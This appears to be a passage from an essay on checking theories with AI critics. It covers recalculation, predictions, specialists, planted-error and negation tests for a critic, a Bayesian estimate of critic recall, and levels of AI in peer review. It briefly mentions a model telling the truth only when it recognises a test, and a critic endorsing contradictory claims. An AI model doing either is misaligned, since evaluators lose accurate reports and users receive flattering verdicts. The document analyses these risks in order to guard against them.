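The calculation refutes the claim that an uncertain robot always has a reason to wait. It can't show how often real people err or whether a real robot would reason this way. Simulations are usually better at refuting general claims than at confirming them, because they may not include the case where the claim fails. A simulation is also much less independent if the model that wrote the theory writes the code, since the model may build in the same assumption. For example, a simulation that assumed a perfect human would have supported the theory every time.

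A calculation is more convincing when it reaches the answer by a different method. In February 2026 physicists and OpenAI released a paper on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro had guessed the paper's key formula and another OpenAI model had proved it. According to a passage from the paper quoted by Roberts (2026), the researchers also checked the formula by hand using an established recursion, which calculates such quantities step by step. They then showed that the formula satisfies several identities that are not obvious from looking at it. A wrong formula might satisfy one of these identities by luck, but probably not all of them.

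### Predictions, earlier results and specialists

A theory about the world can also predict something that nobody has observed yet. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates the value of such predictions with general relativity. Einstein's theory explained a discrepancy of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known about it for decades. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, and astronomers first checked this during an eclipse in 1919. The second result is stronger evidence because a theorist can't adjust a theory, even unconsciously, to fit a measurement that doesn't exist yet.

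The company that called its model honest after a test of 500 questions could do the same. Its framework implies that the model will rarely give false answers to customers who hope for a particular answer. The company could write down the highest error rate it would accept, then collect such conversations and count the false answers. If the rate exceeded that limit, something in the framework would be wrong, but the company would not know whether it was the definition or the assumption that the test resembles real use. A rate within the limit would support the claim about customers but leave the definition open to Objection A, that a model may tell the truth only when it recognises a test.

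Searching for a contrary result takes less effort. A physicist who relied on von Neumann's argument in 1950 could have found Grete Hermann's criticism, which had been in print for 15 years. Models are useful for this because the evidence they return is a document the author can read. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open only because he knew of no solution. His mistake also shows that even a specialist's failure to find a result is weak evidence that none exists.

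A specialist can tell whether an unstated assumption is a real gap or "folklore", a result that everyone in an area knows but few people write down. When Woodruff offered authors Google's reviewing tool in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, he warned that it sometimes lacked folklore. The tool could therefore object to an unstated assumption that specialists would accept.

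A specialist who redoes the work, rather than only reading it, adds still more evidence. Phillip Engel told Quanta Magazine that he had done all the computations needed to convince himself of a new result by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Other mathematicians had criticised Alpöge's write-up of the result.

But specialists make mistakes too. Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished physics problems, with solutions, from physicists at the top of their fields. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched nearly 90% of the solutions. When the researchers asked it to find its errors in the rest, it argued that the physicists were wrong. It had answered 49 of the 50 correctly, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers every day. Recalculation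 could settle these disputes, but if a specialist and a model disagree about whether a definition captures "honesty", the author can only weigh the reasons each gives.

### Testing a critic on one's own proposal

Before relying on a critic's verdict, an author can run some small tests on the critic itself:

| Test | Warning sign | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh session with only the current text | The new critic raises serious objections that the old one had dropped | A few experiments |
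| Hide who wrote the text | The verdict improves when the critic knows the author | Mixed experiments |
| Plant an error | The critic misses it | Many experiments on models in general |
| Submit a sound text as a control | The critic objects to it just as strongly | Several experiments |
| Submit the proposal's negation | It wins equal praise | Indirect evidence |

Using a fresh session is the easiest step, and both the *ProofCouncil* case and Kim and Khashabi's experiment support it. The evidence for hiding authorship is weaker. Wang and colleagues and Alharbi reached different results, and in both studies the critic saw institution names rather than a user's statement that "this is my theory". Removing that phrase has no drawback, so an author may as well do it.

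A control should be about as long and difficult as the proposal, and preferably obscure, because a model may recognise a famous argument as an accepted one. Controls matter because some models, such as Gemma 3 27B, object to nearly everything.

In the negation test, the author writes an equally careful case for the opposite conclusion and submits it in a separate session. For example, the company could argue that passing its test does not show honesty in real use. The author should ask the critic whether each conclusion is correct, since a fair critic might call both essays well argued. If the critic endorses both conclusions, its approval of the original is not evidence that the original is correct.

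MathArena's figures suggest this would happen fairly often, at least with older models. When its researchers asked a neutral question, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 81.3% of the true statements and 39.3% of the altered versions that contradicted them. The two rates add up to 120.6%, so it must have accepted both statements in at least a fifth of the pairs.

Two precautions in the wording of the request are easy to copy and can make all these tests more informative, though neither guarantees a good review. For *OpenProblemBench* (2026), four models from different companies review a fixed text without seeing one another's conclusions. They may recompute results and check sources, but they must not fill in a missing lemma themselves. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) has its critic treat the proof as untrusted and allows the verdict "inconclusive", so an author can distinguish a critic that checked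 an argument and found it sound from one that could not decide.

### A critic that misses two errors out of four

Suppose an author makes four copies of a draft, plants one serious error in each, and the critic finds two of the four. The author also submits five sound arguments, and the critic raises a serious objection to one. This suggests a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The critic then reviews the real draft and finds nothing serious. If the author thought beforehand that the draft had a 40% chance of a serious flaw, the chance is now

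(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.20 / 0.68 = 29%.

It is therefore mildly reassuring when the critic raises no objection. But four planted errors are a tiny sample, and a critic that finds two of them could plausibly have a true recall from about 7% to 93%. With 93% recall, the chance of a flaw when the critic raises no objection would fall to 6%. With 7% recall, it would rise to 44%, because the critic would object to sound arguments more often than to flawed ones. Using a dozen planted errors would narrow this range, although the result also depends on whether they resemble the mistakes the author is likely to have made.

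The author should also look at which errors the critic missed. Suppose it found two faulty calculations but missed two deleted premises, and that it does in general catch every faulty calculation and no missing premise. If the two kinds of flaw were equally likely at the start, the chance of a flaw is still 29%, but any flaw must now be a missing premise. Running the same critic again would not lower that chance. Suppose a colleague notices half of all missing premises, with the same false alarm rate as the critic and unrelated mistakes. If the colleague also finds nothing, the chance falls to 21%. If the central argument is precise enough to formalise, doing so could reduce the chance much further, because the proof would fail wherever it needed a missing premise.

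### Who makes the final decision

Jayaram and colleagues, who built Google's Paper Assistant Tool, propose four levels of collaboration between people and AI in reviewing, partly modelled on the levels of automation for cars:

1. Authors use AI to find and fix problems before they submit a paper.
2. Human reviewers use AI to understand a paper and draft a review, for which they remain responsible.
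3. AI writes a full review alongside or in place of human reviewers, and a person decides. At this level it judges only objective matters such as whether a proof is valid. At an intermediate level, 3.5, it also rates the paper or recommends a decision.
4. AI runs the whole process, including the decision.

At the first level, AI may remove a paper's obvious faults and make weak work look strong, so reviewers have to work harder to find the remaining faults. At the second level, reviewers may have to spend their time checking the AI's objections instead of the paper. If a conference has no clear policy on AI, reviewers may also hide that they used it and defend a mistaken objection to protect their reputation. Jayaram and colleagues suggest letting authors flag objections that they think a model invented.

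The case for the fourth level begins with the inconsistency of human reviewers. In the NeurIPS experiment of 2021, two human committees made different decisions on 23% of the papers, while random choices at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. Without the borderline papers, the committees still differed on 16%. Jayaram and colleagues think AI could eventually be more consistent and precise than human reviewers. They imagine an archive that hosts only papers an AI has vetted over several rounds. These papers would have a status between preprints and human-reviewed publications.

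Consistency alone is not a good enough reason to automate reviewing, since a system that rejected every paper would be consistent. A human decision also leaves someone accountable for a judgement that can affect a career. Jayaram and colleagues worry that automated reviewing could reduce the diversity of opinion, particularly in the humanities, and that authors could learn to exploit the system.

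But leaving the decision to a person doesn't ensure an independent check. In the most extreme version of the third level, models write all the reviews and the human editor reads nothing else. If every model has missed a hidden premise, the editor has no way to learn of it and will approve the paper. The Yang–Mills committee did not have time to follow every step either, but its members compared the theorem with the problem themselves. An editor with a spare hour would probably do more good by reading a paper's definitions and main assumptions than another model's review.
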